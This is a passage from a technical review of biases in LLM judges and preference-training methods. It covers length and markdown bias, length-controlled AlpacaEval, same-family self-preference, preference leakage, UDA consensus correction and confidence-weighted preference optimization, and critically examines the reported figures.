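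On MT-Bench, comparison did better than separate scoring, but the table exaggerates its advantage because separate scores were often equal, and a tie counted as wrong if people had picked a winner. On another set of ordinary pairs, Jeong and colleagues used finer scores and had no ties. There, GPT-4o scored 93.9% with comparison and 90.2% with separate scoring.

The judges often identified the flaw in an answer but chose that answer anyway. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weakness of the chosen answer. In one LLMBar case, the task is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists many uses of AI. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list for its breadth when it compared the answers directly. When it analysed the list alone, it pointed out that the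 task called for a single example.

Jeong and colleagues report that PRePair improved accuracy on the adversarial pairs by 24.48% on average. This figure is the average of six judges' relative gains. The average gain in percentage points is about 11, or perhaps closer to 9, because the paper gives two different starting scores for Llama 3.1. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On MT-Bench, PRePair lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 3.1 points and GPT-4's by 2.6, so it can make judges less accurate on ordinary pairs.

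PRePair needs one extra run per answer, but the judge can reuse each analysis, so comparing six candidates in both orders takes 36 runs instead of 30.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a larger difference between the two approaches. They took the answer that a judge had ranked lower and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and in 9% when it scored them separately. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

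They also gave the judges pairs in which both answers followed all the formatting instructions being assessed. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs when scoring them separately, but declared ties in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly, even though the prompt allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Average scores for the two answers differed by less than 0.4 on a ten-point scale, but the judges picked winners when comparing them and often changed their verdicts when they repeated the comparison.

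Scoring answers separately may look more robust partly because it is less sensitive to all differences, including real ones. In preference training, a tie is at least a sign to the developer that the pair may not be worth using.

### Markdown and the side effects of repairs

Soumik (2026), also titled *Judging the Judges*, compared nine prompting and aggregation methods on five judges released in 2024 and 2025. The methods included a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, order swaps and majority votes. The strongest method on MT-Bench combined a rubric, reasoning and an order swap.

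To measure bias, Soumik wrote pairs in which neither answer should win. Each style pair had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold text. Each length pair had a short answer and the same answer with added filler. Each bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so 0 means no preference. The last two columns show agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

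| Judge | Style bias | Length bias, simple prompt | Length bias, combined method | Agreement, simple prompt | Agreement, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

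The combined method made four of the five judges more favourable to padded answers, including three whose agreement with people rose substantially. With only 50 length pairs, changes of 0.12 could be due to chance, but GPT-4o's rise of 0.32 is less likely to be. A developer who chooses a prompt by its agreement with people could therefore increase the length bias without noticing.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the style bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro. The combined method raised Claude's bias from 0.68 to 0.73 and barely changed Gemini Pro's, from 0.76 to 0.74. Soumik recommends converting answers to the same format before judging, so the judge has no formatting differences to ignore.

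A judge's preference for markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the style pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues used more raters and more pairs, and found that people favoured structured answers about as often as the reward models did.

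The subject may explain part of the difference. Gemini Pro's style bias was 1.00 in mathematics and 0.25 in creative writing. Headings and lists can make a calculation easier to follow, while a short story rarely needs them. Putting all answers into the same format would also remove this benefit.

### When a longer answer is better

Suppose someone asks how to bleed a radiator. One answer explains how to open the valve. A longer one adds that the heating should be off and the water cool. A third is as long as the second, but only because it praises the question and repeats the instructions at the end. A judge should prefer the second answer to the first, but should not prefer the third to the first.

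Soumik tested for this by adding 25 pairs, each made up of a complete answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Llama 3.3, at 88%, also had the strongest preference for filler, so the same judge can penalise missing content and still reward padding.

A judge that ignored length would not favor padded answers, but neither would one that always preferred short answers. A developer needs to test the judge on both padded answers and answers that are longer because they are more complete, to tell whether a repair has removed the preference for padding or stopped the judge from rewarding completeness.

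### What length-controlled win rates assume

AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind several results for PairRM, uses a statistical correction for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced it to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline model's. They fit the judge's verdicts with

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(a + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + d_x\right)$$

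where $a$ is the difference in ability between the two models, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The tanh function limits the effect of very large differences in length. They then set $\Delta L$ to zero and average the predicted probabilities.

The correction made it much harder to game the benchmark by changing the length of answers. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when the model was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement is weaker (p = 0.07).

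The formula does not distinguish between the reasons longer answers win. If a model's longer answers contain more useful facts, $\phi$ includes the value of those facts as well as the value of padding, and setting $\Delta L$ to zero removes both.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate also requires each model to produce both long and short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the version of Snorkel AI's model that submits the best of 16 answers averaged 2,616 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for the GPT-4 Turbo baseline. If few of Snorkel's answers were as short as the baseline's, its corrected win rate depends on extrapolation.

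A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting weak answers to a few characters, so that the formula attributes their losses to length. Dubois and colleagues used this method to raise a deliberately damaged model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

Dubois and colleagues suggest using the same correction in preference training. Suppose a judge gives the longer answer a 65% chance of winning, $\phi$ is 1, and the answers differ in length by one standard deviation. Subtracting the length term reduces the chance to 46%, so the shorter answer becomes the chosen answer. This fixes the label if the extra text is padding, but it creates an error if it is the warning about hot water.

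### Estimating several biases together

Correcting for length alone can give the wrong estimate if length is related to another bias. For example, if a judge favours its own model family and that family writes long answers, some of the favouritism will look like a preference for length. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, therefore add several terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

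$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma + \beta\,\Delta L + \lambda_{A,r} - \lambda_{B,r}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability, $\gamma$ is the effect of being shown first, $\beta$ is the effect of length, and $\lambda_{A,r}$ is judge $r$'s preference for model $A$ beyond what its ability explains. $\Delta L$ is now in standard deviations. They also let the position effect vary between judges, and fit this statistical model to GPT-4's comparisons and single-answer scores from MT-Bench.

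The last column below shows what each estimate means for two equally good answers.

| Effect | Estimate | Chance of winning for the favoured answer |
|---|---|---|
| Second position | 0.165 | 54% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.163 | 54% |
| Same model family as the judge | 0.411 | 60% |

The 95% interval for length runs from 0.058 to 0.268. The printed interval for position includes zero, but the sign of one end is probably a misprint, because changing it would centre the interval on the estimate. Katoch and colleagues give no interval for the family effect.

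They describe the length effect as independent of quality, but their formula assigns each language model a single ability for all prompts. If a model gives an answer that is both longer and better than usual, the formula can attribute the improvement to length. Adding more bias terms does not solve this problem.

The family estimate is less certain still. If GPT-4 is the only judge, giving every OpenAI model a bonus of 0.411 predicts the same comparisons as raising each one's ability by that amount. Favouritism and better answers therefore look the same in the data, and the split between them depends on other assumptions in the fit. Katoch and colleagues also report that models from the judge's family moved up after the correction, although removing a bias in their favour should move them down. Adding judges from other families would help separate the two effects, as long as those judges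 don't share GPT-4's preferences.

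## Who Judges Matters: measuring whether judges favour their own family

If a strong model picks its own answers over a weak model's 90% of the time, it may be favouring itself, or its answers may be better. Katoch and colleagues faced the same ambiguity in GPT-4's verdicts.

Even a large raw preference by a judge for its own answers is therefore hard to interpret. Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had four language models compare dictionary definitions, some written by the same models. They report self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points. If a model wrote the clearest definitions, at least part of its preference for them was justified.

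### Changing the judge

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge compared answers it had written, so the study measures favouritism towards a family, not towards a single model.

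The usual way to measure whether a judge favours its own family is to take its support for that family and subtract its average support for the others. The invented numbers below illustrate a problem with this method. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that a family wins with a given judge.

| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers | Own family minus other families | Own family minus other judges' support for it |
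|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 48 | 28 | 36 | 6 |
| B | 68 | 54 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 68 | 48 | 34 | −24 | 6 |

Family A writes the best answers and family C the worst, so an unbiased judge would give families A, B and C 70, 50 and 30 points. All three judges are equally biased: each adds 4 points to its own family and takes 2 from each of the others. Yet the usual statistic makes judge A look heavily biased and judge C look biased against its own family. The last column compares different judges' support for the same family, which cancels out the quality of the answers and gives the same result for every judge.

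Awuni and colleagues show this algebraically. They write judge $j$'s support for family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the family's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is this judge's extra support for it. With four families, comparing across a judge's row gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, which mixes strength with favouritism. Comparing down the family's column gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, which contains only the favouritism.

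The two methods gave very different results on the real data, shown here in percentage points:

| Family | Usual statistic | Corrected lift | 95% interval for the lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 16.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 to 10.2 |
| Llama | about 6 | 3.4 | 0.7 to 6.0 |
| Gemma | about 6 | 8.4 | 5.6 to 11.1 |
| Yi | −0.4 | 7.6 | 5.0 to 10.3 |

The usual statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' strength, as estimated by a Bradley-Terry model, while the corrected lift had a correlation of −0.24. Four families are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the algebra shows that the confound exists, whatever its size.

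The average lift was 6.7 points, and it was 6.6 when smaller judges repeated part of the experiment at higher numerical precision. The lift stayed positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the average to 3.7.

The corrected lift is relative, so it cannot show whether the Qwen judge is too generous to Qwen or the other three judges are too harsh on it. The same-family judge could even be the most accurate, perhaps because it follows its own family's style of explanation more easily.

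Awuni and colleagues repeated the analysis on 248 pairs that people had also judged. Adding the human verdicts moved the same-family coefficient only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. This makes it less likely that differences in answer quality explain the result, but it does not show that same-family judges make more mistakes. Testing that would require counting how often they choose their own family's answer when people prefer the other one.

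### Familiar text

A judge might favour answers from its own family because their text is familiar. To test this, Awuni and colleagues measured how probable each answer was under the judge's own model. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest. A typical token therefore had a probability of about 50% in the first case and 25% in the second.

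When Awuni and colleagues added this measure to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Judges also tended to favour the more predictable answer in general. They do not claim that familiarity causes 61% of the effect. A judge may find an answer predictable because it has qualities that the judge rightly values, and adding any variable can shift the coefficients in this kind of regression. A better test would vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

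### Reversals and the choice of panel

When the two answers swapped places, the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Gemma did so on 78.8% of pairs and Qwen on 42.1%. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, independently of order, its verdicts conflict with probability $2p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 50%. Gemma's rate therefore requires a strong position bias.

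Awuni and colleagues counted pairs with reversed verdicts as ties, which hides any family preference on those pairs. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. That figure isn't a corrected estimate, because a disproportionate share of the consistent pairs comes from the steadier judges, and those pairs may differ in content from the rest.

The choice of judges also affected who won. Replacing the balanced panel of four with one in which one judge shared a family with one candidate changed 18.5% of outcomes. Using only Qwen judges changed 22.1%, and using only Gemma judges changed 58.3%. Family preference does not explain all of these changes, because replacing a judge also changes the panel's random errors and other biases. Awuni and colleagues attribute much of the Gemma figure to position bias.

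### Changing the answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used the same judge throughout and varied the answer it judged. They chose questions that the judge had answered wrongly or less well than another model, so that a vote for its own answer would be a mistake.

Suppose a judge wrongly dates a treaty to 1815, and another model gives the correct date. The judge then compares the two and gives its own answer a 45% chance of being better. This looks like favouritism, but perhaps the judge just knows little about treaties. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced its answer with a third model's wrong answer. If the judge gives that one a 40% chance, only 5 points remain that could come from authorship:

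$$\Delta = s(\text{own answer}, \text{reference}) - s(\text{other model's answer}, \text{reference})$$

Here $s$ is the probability of voting for the inferior answer over the better one.

They applied this baseline to experiments from four earlier papers, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. It accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference previously measured, and about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. One of the four papers, *Beyond the Surface* by Chen, Wang and colleagues, had already used outside verdicts to separate self-preference from quality. Knowing which answer is better is therefore not enough to identify self-preference, because a judge that wrongly prefers its own answer may make the same mistake about any model's answer.

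The 89.6% reduction is weaker evidence against self-preference than it seems, because the starting figure is the judge's entire probability of voting for its own inferior answer. A judge that guessed at random would start at 50% and end at zero. The average also lets negative results offset positive ones. For example, GPT-4's result on one set of news summaries was −17.8 points, so it preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own.

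Substantial bias remained in some of the larger models. The table shows the Qwen 2.5 family on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Judge | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

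Part of the excess could arise because judges favour answers that agree with their own, whoever wrote them. For example, a judge that dates a treaty to 1815 will favour any answer that gives 1815. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and reported similar but less precise results. The figure for the 72B model rests on only 50 questions, because larger models make fewer mistakes.

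### Pairs of equal quality

Many prompts have no correct answer, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of answers of about equal quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Yang and colleagues then measured how often each model chose its own answer in these pairs, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs without its answers.

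A judge that chose at random might look fair, so a model qualified as a judge only if it identified the better answer in at least 80% of pairs whose scores were 2.5 points or more apart.

More capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and some were more biased. This fits the pattern in the Qwen family. Yang and colleagues reduced the bias by 31.5% on average by having the judge compare the answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity.

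The scoring cost only about $78, but the method relies on two models to decide which answers are equal in quality. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the threshold for equal quality, so some of the "equal" pairs probably were not equal. In a check focused on close cases, human groupings agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs.

### Preference Leakage

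A judge can also favour a model from another family if that model learned from the judge's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a smaller model, which they call a student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students' answers in pairs.

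Their measure compares judges on the same student, like the corrected estimator in *Who Judges Matters*. For each student, it averages the win rates under the two judges, then calculates how far the win rate under the related judge exceeds that average, as a percentage of the average. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' percentages. If each student wins 60% of comparisons under its related judge and 40% under the other, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

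With Mistral-7B students, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% between GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students showed the same pattern. Every large score involves Gemini. If GPT-4o and Llama each favoured their own students, the score between them should also have been clearly positive. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and Gemini's differ. If so, a judge from another family is not always independent.

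Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation | What they tested | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | A student of the judge wrote the data for a new student | 19.3% or 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | For example, GPT-4o wrote the data and GPT-4 Turbo judged | 8.9% |
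| Same family, different series | For example, GPT-4o wrote the data and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged | 2.8% |

One inheritance figure comes from reusing the original prompts and the other from using new ones. In both cases, the preference passed through an extra model with little loss. All the scores come from Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, a combination that already had a large effect, so the effect may be smaller for other combinations.

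The score also depends on how the student learns. It fell from 23.6% with supervised fine-tuning on a model's answers to 5.2% with DPO on that model's verdicts. With DPO, the student doesn't imitate the judge's writing, but it may still pick up some of the judge's preferences. A developer who labels preference pairs with one model and tests the policy with the same one should therefore expect a somewhat inflated result.

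The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, while a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore contained features that distinguished the students, and the judges may have responded to these features without being able to identify the student.

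Rewriting the answers to remove those traces helped only partly. Changing the style lowered the score for GPT-4o and Gemini's students from 17.5% to 9.0%, but for Llama and Gemini's students only from 18.8% to 14.6%. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed the stylistic differences more completely. They suggest that judges can recognise their own answers by meaning as well as by wording.

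### A judge from another family

How much family preference affects training data depends on where the candidate answers come from. If both come from the same policy, a bonus for the policy's family applies to both and cancels out, though the judge could still favour whichever answer is more predictable to it. If the candidates come from several models, as in PairRanker's experiments, the bonus can change the label.

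Choosing a judge unrelated to any of the candidates removes the direct bonus a judge gives its own family, and costs nothing extra. But it is hard to know which models are related, because developers often do not disclose what they trained on, and a model with a different name may have learned from the judge's answers. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording the probability the judge assigns to each answer. A large difference between candidates is a warning, although measuring it requires access to those probabilities.

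Changing the prompt is a weaker remedy than adjusting the judge's outputs. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how often the judge wrongly favoured the student, minus how often it wrongly favoured the other model. The difference was 17.8 points with the original prompt, 18.3 with a modified prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. It fell to 7.3 when they estimated the bias on separate examples and adjusted the judge's outputs. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning gave inconsistent results and seemed to increase self-preference in Qwen models.

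### A mixed panel

A panel with one judge from each candidate family gives every family one favourable judge. In the invented table above, averaging the three judges' figures gives exactly the unbiased values of 70, 50 and 30, because the three biases are equal. The real lifts ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points, so a balanced panel would leave a small advantage for Gemma and a small disadvantage for Llama.

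Averaging across a panel of judges cannot remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for padded answers. Awuni and colleagues cite evidence that diverse panels can outperform single judges. They also cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which Guneet Kohli argues that correlated errors undermine such panels. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues report that their polling method, Genii, reduces judges' preference bias.

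A panel also takes a lot of compute. If four judges each read every pair in both orders, each pair needs eight runs, so a developer with 100,000 pairs would need 800,000 runs.

### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, use a panel to train a correction that then applies to each judge separately. Ten models answered prompts and judged one another's answers. The method, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, starts from Elo ratings, which go up or down after each comparison:

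$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(r - \hat{p})$$

Here $R_i$ is the rating of model $i$, $r$ is 1 if it won and 0 if it lost, $\hat{p}$ is the win probability computed from the current ratings, and $K$ sets the step size. UDA adds a small network that replaces $K$ and $r$ with its own values for each comparison. The network can therefore shrink the effect of a suspect verdict or turn a win into a partial win. Its inputs include how closely each answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt.

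The network learns, without human labels, to bring each judge's ratings close to the average of all ten. On 100 new prompts with human preferences, this reduced the spread between judges by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with people's ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. Before the correction, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below the other judges' average to 56% above it. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above.

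Agreement between the judges is not evidence of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues removed the inputs about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with each other even more, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.51.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that, under a simplified model of the method, moving judges towards the average never increases their total bias, although individual judges can get worse. Suppose three judges overrate a model by 30, 30 and 0 points. Moving each one halfway to the average of 20 gives 25, 25 and 10. The total is still 60, but the judge that was accurate now overrates the model by 10 points. If the biases are 30, −30 and 0, the same step halves the total and leaves the accurate judge unchanged. The method therefore depends on judges having opposing biases, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it could reinforce a bias that most judges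 share.

The ratings they published show who gained and who lost:

| Judge | Correlation with people before UDA | After UDA |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4-plus | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| glm-4-flash | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 | −0.17 | 0.45 |

The two best judges were the only ones that got worse. The two worst account for about four fifths of the average improvement, while the other eight together rose only from about 0.83 to 0.87. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving less weight to judges with a poor record. This would protect the good judges, but it requires some way to measure which judges are good.

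Averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89, higher than the 0.81 that the corrected judges reached on average. UDA is therefore most useful to a developer who can run only one judge on new prompts and doesn't know whether that judge is good. A developer with enough human labels to identify glm-4-plus as the best judge could have used it uncorrected and done slightly better than the averaged panel.

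## Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization: giving sure verdicts more weight

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO) changes how much each of a judge's verdicts counts in training, whereas the corrections described so far change the verdicts or ratings themselves. Afzali and colleagues designed it for small, cheap judges, which make many mistakes. A pair affects the policy strongly when the judge scores its two answers very differently, and hardly at all when the scores are nearly equal.

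### From margin to weight

CW-PO's judge is a small reward model that has learned from human labels. Once it has labelled the other pairs, the program multiplies the policy's loss on each one by

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(m) - 0.5\big)$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the chosen answer. It is never negative, so $C$ runs from 0 to 1. A margin of 0.2 gives $\sigma(m) = 0.55$ and a weight of 0.10. A margin of 2 gives 0.88 and a weight of 0.76.

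The formula makes sense if $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the verdict is right. Among 100 verdicts with a margin of 0.2, 55 would be right and 45 wrong, a surplus of 10 right verdicts. Among 100 verdicts with a margin of 2, the surplus would be 76. The weight is this surplus divided by the number of verdicts. If $\sigma(m)$ overstates the judge's accuracy, the weight is too high.

Afzali and colleagues used judges with 125 million and 500 million parameters to label data for policies with 1.3 billion to 14 billion. They removed long conversations from HH-RLHF, which left about 71,000 training pairs. They usually trained the judge on 30% of these, or about 21,000 human labels.

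### Results with fewer human labels

The main measure is the share of prompts on which a separate reward model scores the trained policy's answer above the policy's answer from before preference training. A score of 50% therefore means no improvement. The table compares ordinary DPO on all the human labels with CW-DPO (CW-PO with the DPO loss), whose judge learned from 30% of those labels.

| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, CW-DPO | Qwen2.5-7B, all human labels | Qwen2.5-7B, CW-DPO |
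|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 69.2 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 70.2 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 70.8 |
| HH-RLHF, both | 71.9 | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 54.2 | 59.5 | 63.4 | 64.4 |

CW-DPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. In another experiment, it scored 70.3% with 20% of the human labels, against 69.7% for ordinary DPO with all of them. Chance typically moves each score by about 0.7 points even on the full HH-RLHF test set of 3,805 prompts, so the result shows that CW-DPO can do about as well as ordinary DPO with a fifth of the labels, but not that it does better.

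With policies of 13 and 14 billion parameters, Afzali and colleagues also tried two variants of DPO (IPO and rDPO). Averaged over three datasets and all three losses, the weighted method scored 69.1%, compared with 65.8% for human labels on the same pairs. They call this a 5% improvement, which is the relative gain. One of the three datasets was UltraFeedback, whose "human" labels are ratings by GPT-4, so a third of these comparisons were not against human labels.

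The advantage over human labels shrank as the Qwen policies grew:

| Policy | HH-RLHF, gain in points | TL;DR, gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Afzali and colleagues point out that a stronger starting model leaves less room for improvement. This may be part of the reason, but the scores of Qwen policies trained on human labels rose with model size, from 53.4% to 78.8% on HH-RLHF, so there was still room to improve. The OPT family shows no steady trend on HH-RLHF, and on TL;DR its 13-billion-parameter policy did slightly worse with CW-DPO than with human labels. These results give little reason to expect a gain for much larger policies.

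### Weighting or filtering

The idea for the weights came from a simpler experiment, in which Afzali and colleagues trained only on the verdicts with the largest margins. Averaged over the three versions of HH-RLHF, OPT-1.3B scored 66.7% when trained on every verdict and 70.0% when trained on the top 30% by margin. For Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose from 60.8% to 66.9%.

Weighting did even better than filtering. Over the same six combinations of policy and data, CW-DPO averaged 72.3%, while filtering averaged 68.5% with the top 30% and 67.5% with the top 40%. More than half of the lead over the top 30% comes from one case, Qwen2.5-7B on helpfulness, where weighting scored 70.8% and filtering 58.7%. Without that case, the lead is 2.1 points. With weighting, developers also don't have to choose a cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

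They also tried other ways to turn a margin into a weight. The last column is Qwen2.5-7B's average score on the three versions of HH-RLHF.

| Weight | At margin 0.2 | At margin 2 | At margin 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2(\sigma(m) - 0.5)$ | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 72.7 |
| $\min(0.2m, 1)$ | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 70.1 |
| $\sigma(m)$ | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 69.4 |
| $\min(m, 1)$ | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.4 |

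The two best formulas give close pairs the least weight, which fits the idea behind the method. But the differences among the other three are small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

### How firm the gains are

Afzali and colleagues mostly compare CW-DPO with an earlier method by Tao and Li, which also uses a small model's verdicts but weights them equally. The two methods also train their judges differently. Judges trained Tao and Li's way matched human labels on 54.9% of pairs on average, and CW-PO's judges matched them on 64.8%. Some of the difference between the policies must therefore come from better labels rather than from the weighting.

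The filtering experiment offers a cleaner comparison because its unfiltered version uses CW-PO's judge without weights. Adding the weights raised the average from 66.7% to 71.8% for OPT-1.3B and from 60.8% to 72.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. However, the human-label baseline on HH-RLHF differs between experiments. It is 71.1% in one and 61.8% in another for Qwen2.5-7B, and 71.5% and 64.4% for OPT-1.3B. These unexplained differences of seven to nine points are larger than most of the gains that Afzali and colleagues report.

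Each training was run only once because of the cost. The standard deviations in an appendix come from splitting the test prompts into three groups, so they don't show how much the result would change if training were repeated.

The measure of success may also favour labels from a reward model, because the judge and the evaluator are both reward models and may share preferences that people lack. Afzali and colleagues checked this with GPT-4 as the evaluator. With DPO, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers an average of 83.1% of the time for Qwen2.5-14B with weighted labels and 77.8% with human ones. For OPT-13B, the figures were 56.3% and 53.1%. Weighted labels thus also did better under a second kind of judge, though GPT-4 has biases of its own.

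Enlarging the judge from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its agreement with people only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Afzali and colleagues also trained a judge in the style of PairRanker, which reads both answers together. It led to a score of 71.6% on HH-RLHF, compared with 75.2% for the reward model. They suggest that the longer input made the task harder for a small model, and that their length limit then removed more of the training pairs.

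Labels with so many disagreements can match human ones, possibly because people's labels are inconsistent too. A reward model applies the same scoring function to every pair, so its labels may be easier for the policy to learn from, whether or not they are closer to what people want.

### Soft labels

Developers had used a judge's confidence in training before CW-PO. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI had a language model compare answers according to written principles, then trained a reward model on the judge's probabilities. These are called soft labels, unlike hard labels, which record only the winner. When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1. The developers therefore limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which made the trained models less prone to extreme answers. RLAIF, a 2023 method from Google, also trained on soft labels,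 after averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers.

A soft label of $p$ for answer A changes the loss to

$$L = -p \log \sigma(h) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-h)$$

where $h$ is the margin in favour of A that the network being trained has learned so far. At $h = 0$, the slope of this loss is $-(2p-1)/2$. CW-PO's weight for a verdict with probability $p$ is $2p-1$, and its slope at the same point is also $-(2p-1)/2$. The two methods therefore push equally hard at the start.

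Soft labels and confidence weights differ later in training. With a soft label of 0.55, the loss is lowest when the margin $h$ is 0.2, and training reduces the margin if it goes above that. CW-PO gives the same pair a weight of 0.10, which makes its updates smaller, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Constitutional AI was also cautious by comparison. With its limit of 0.6, no pair can influence the model more at the start of training than a CW-PO pair with a weight of 0.20, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41.

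### Does confident mean correct?

Calibration requires that verdicts with a stated probability of 0.88, for example, are right about 88% of the time, which has to be checked against labels. Afzali and colleagues call $C$ "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1, but a judge that gave every verdict a weight of 0.9 would also stay within these bounds.

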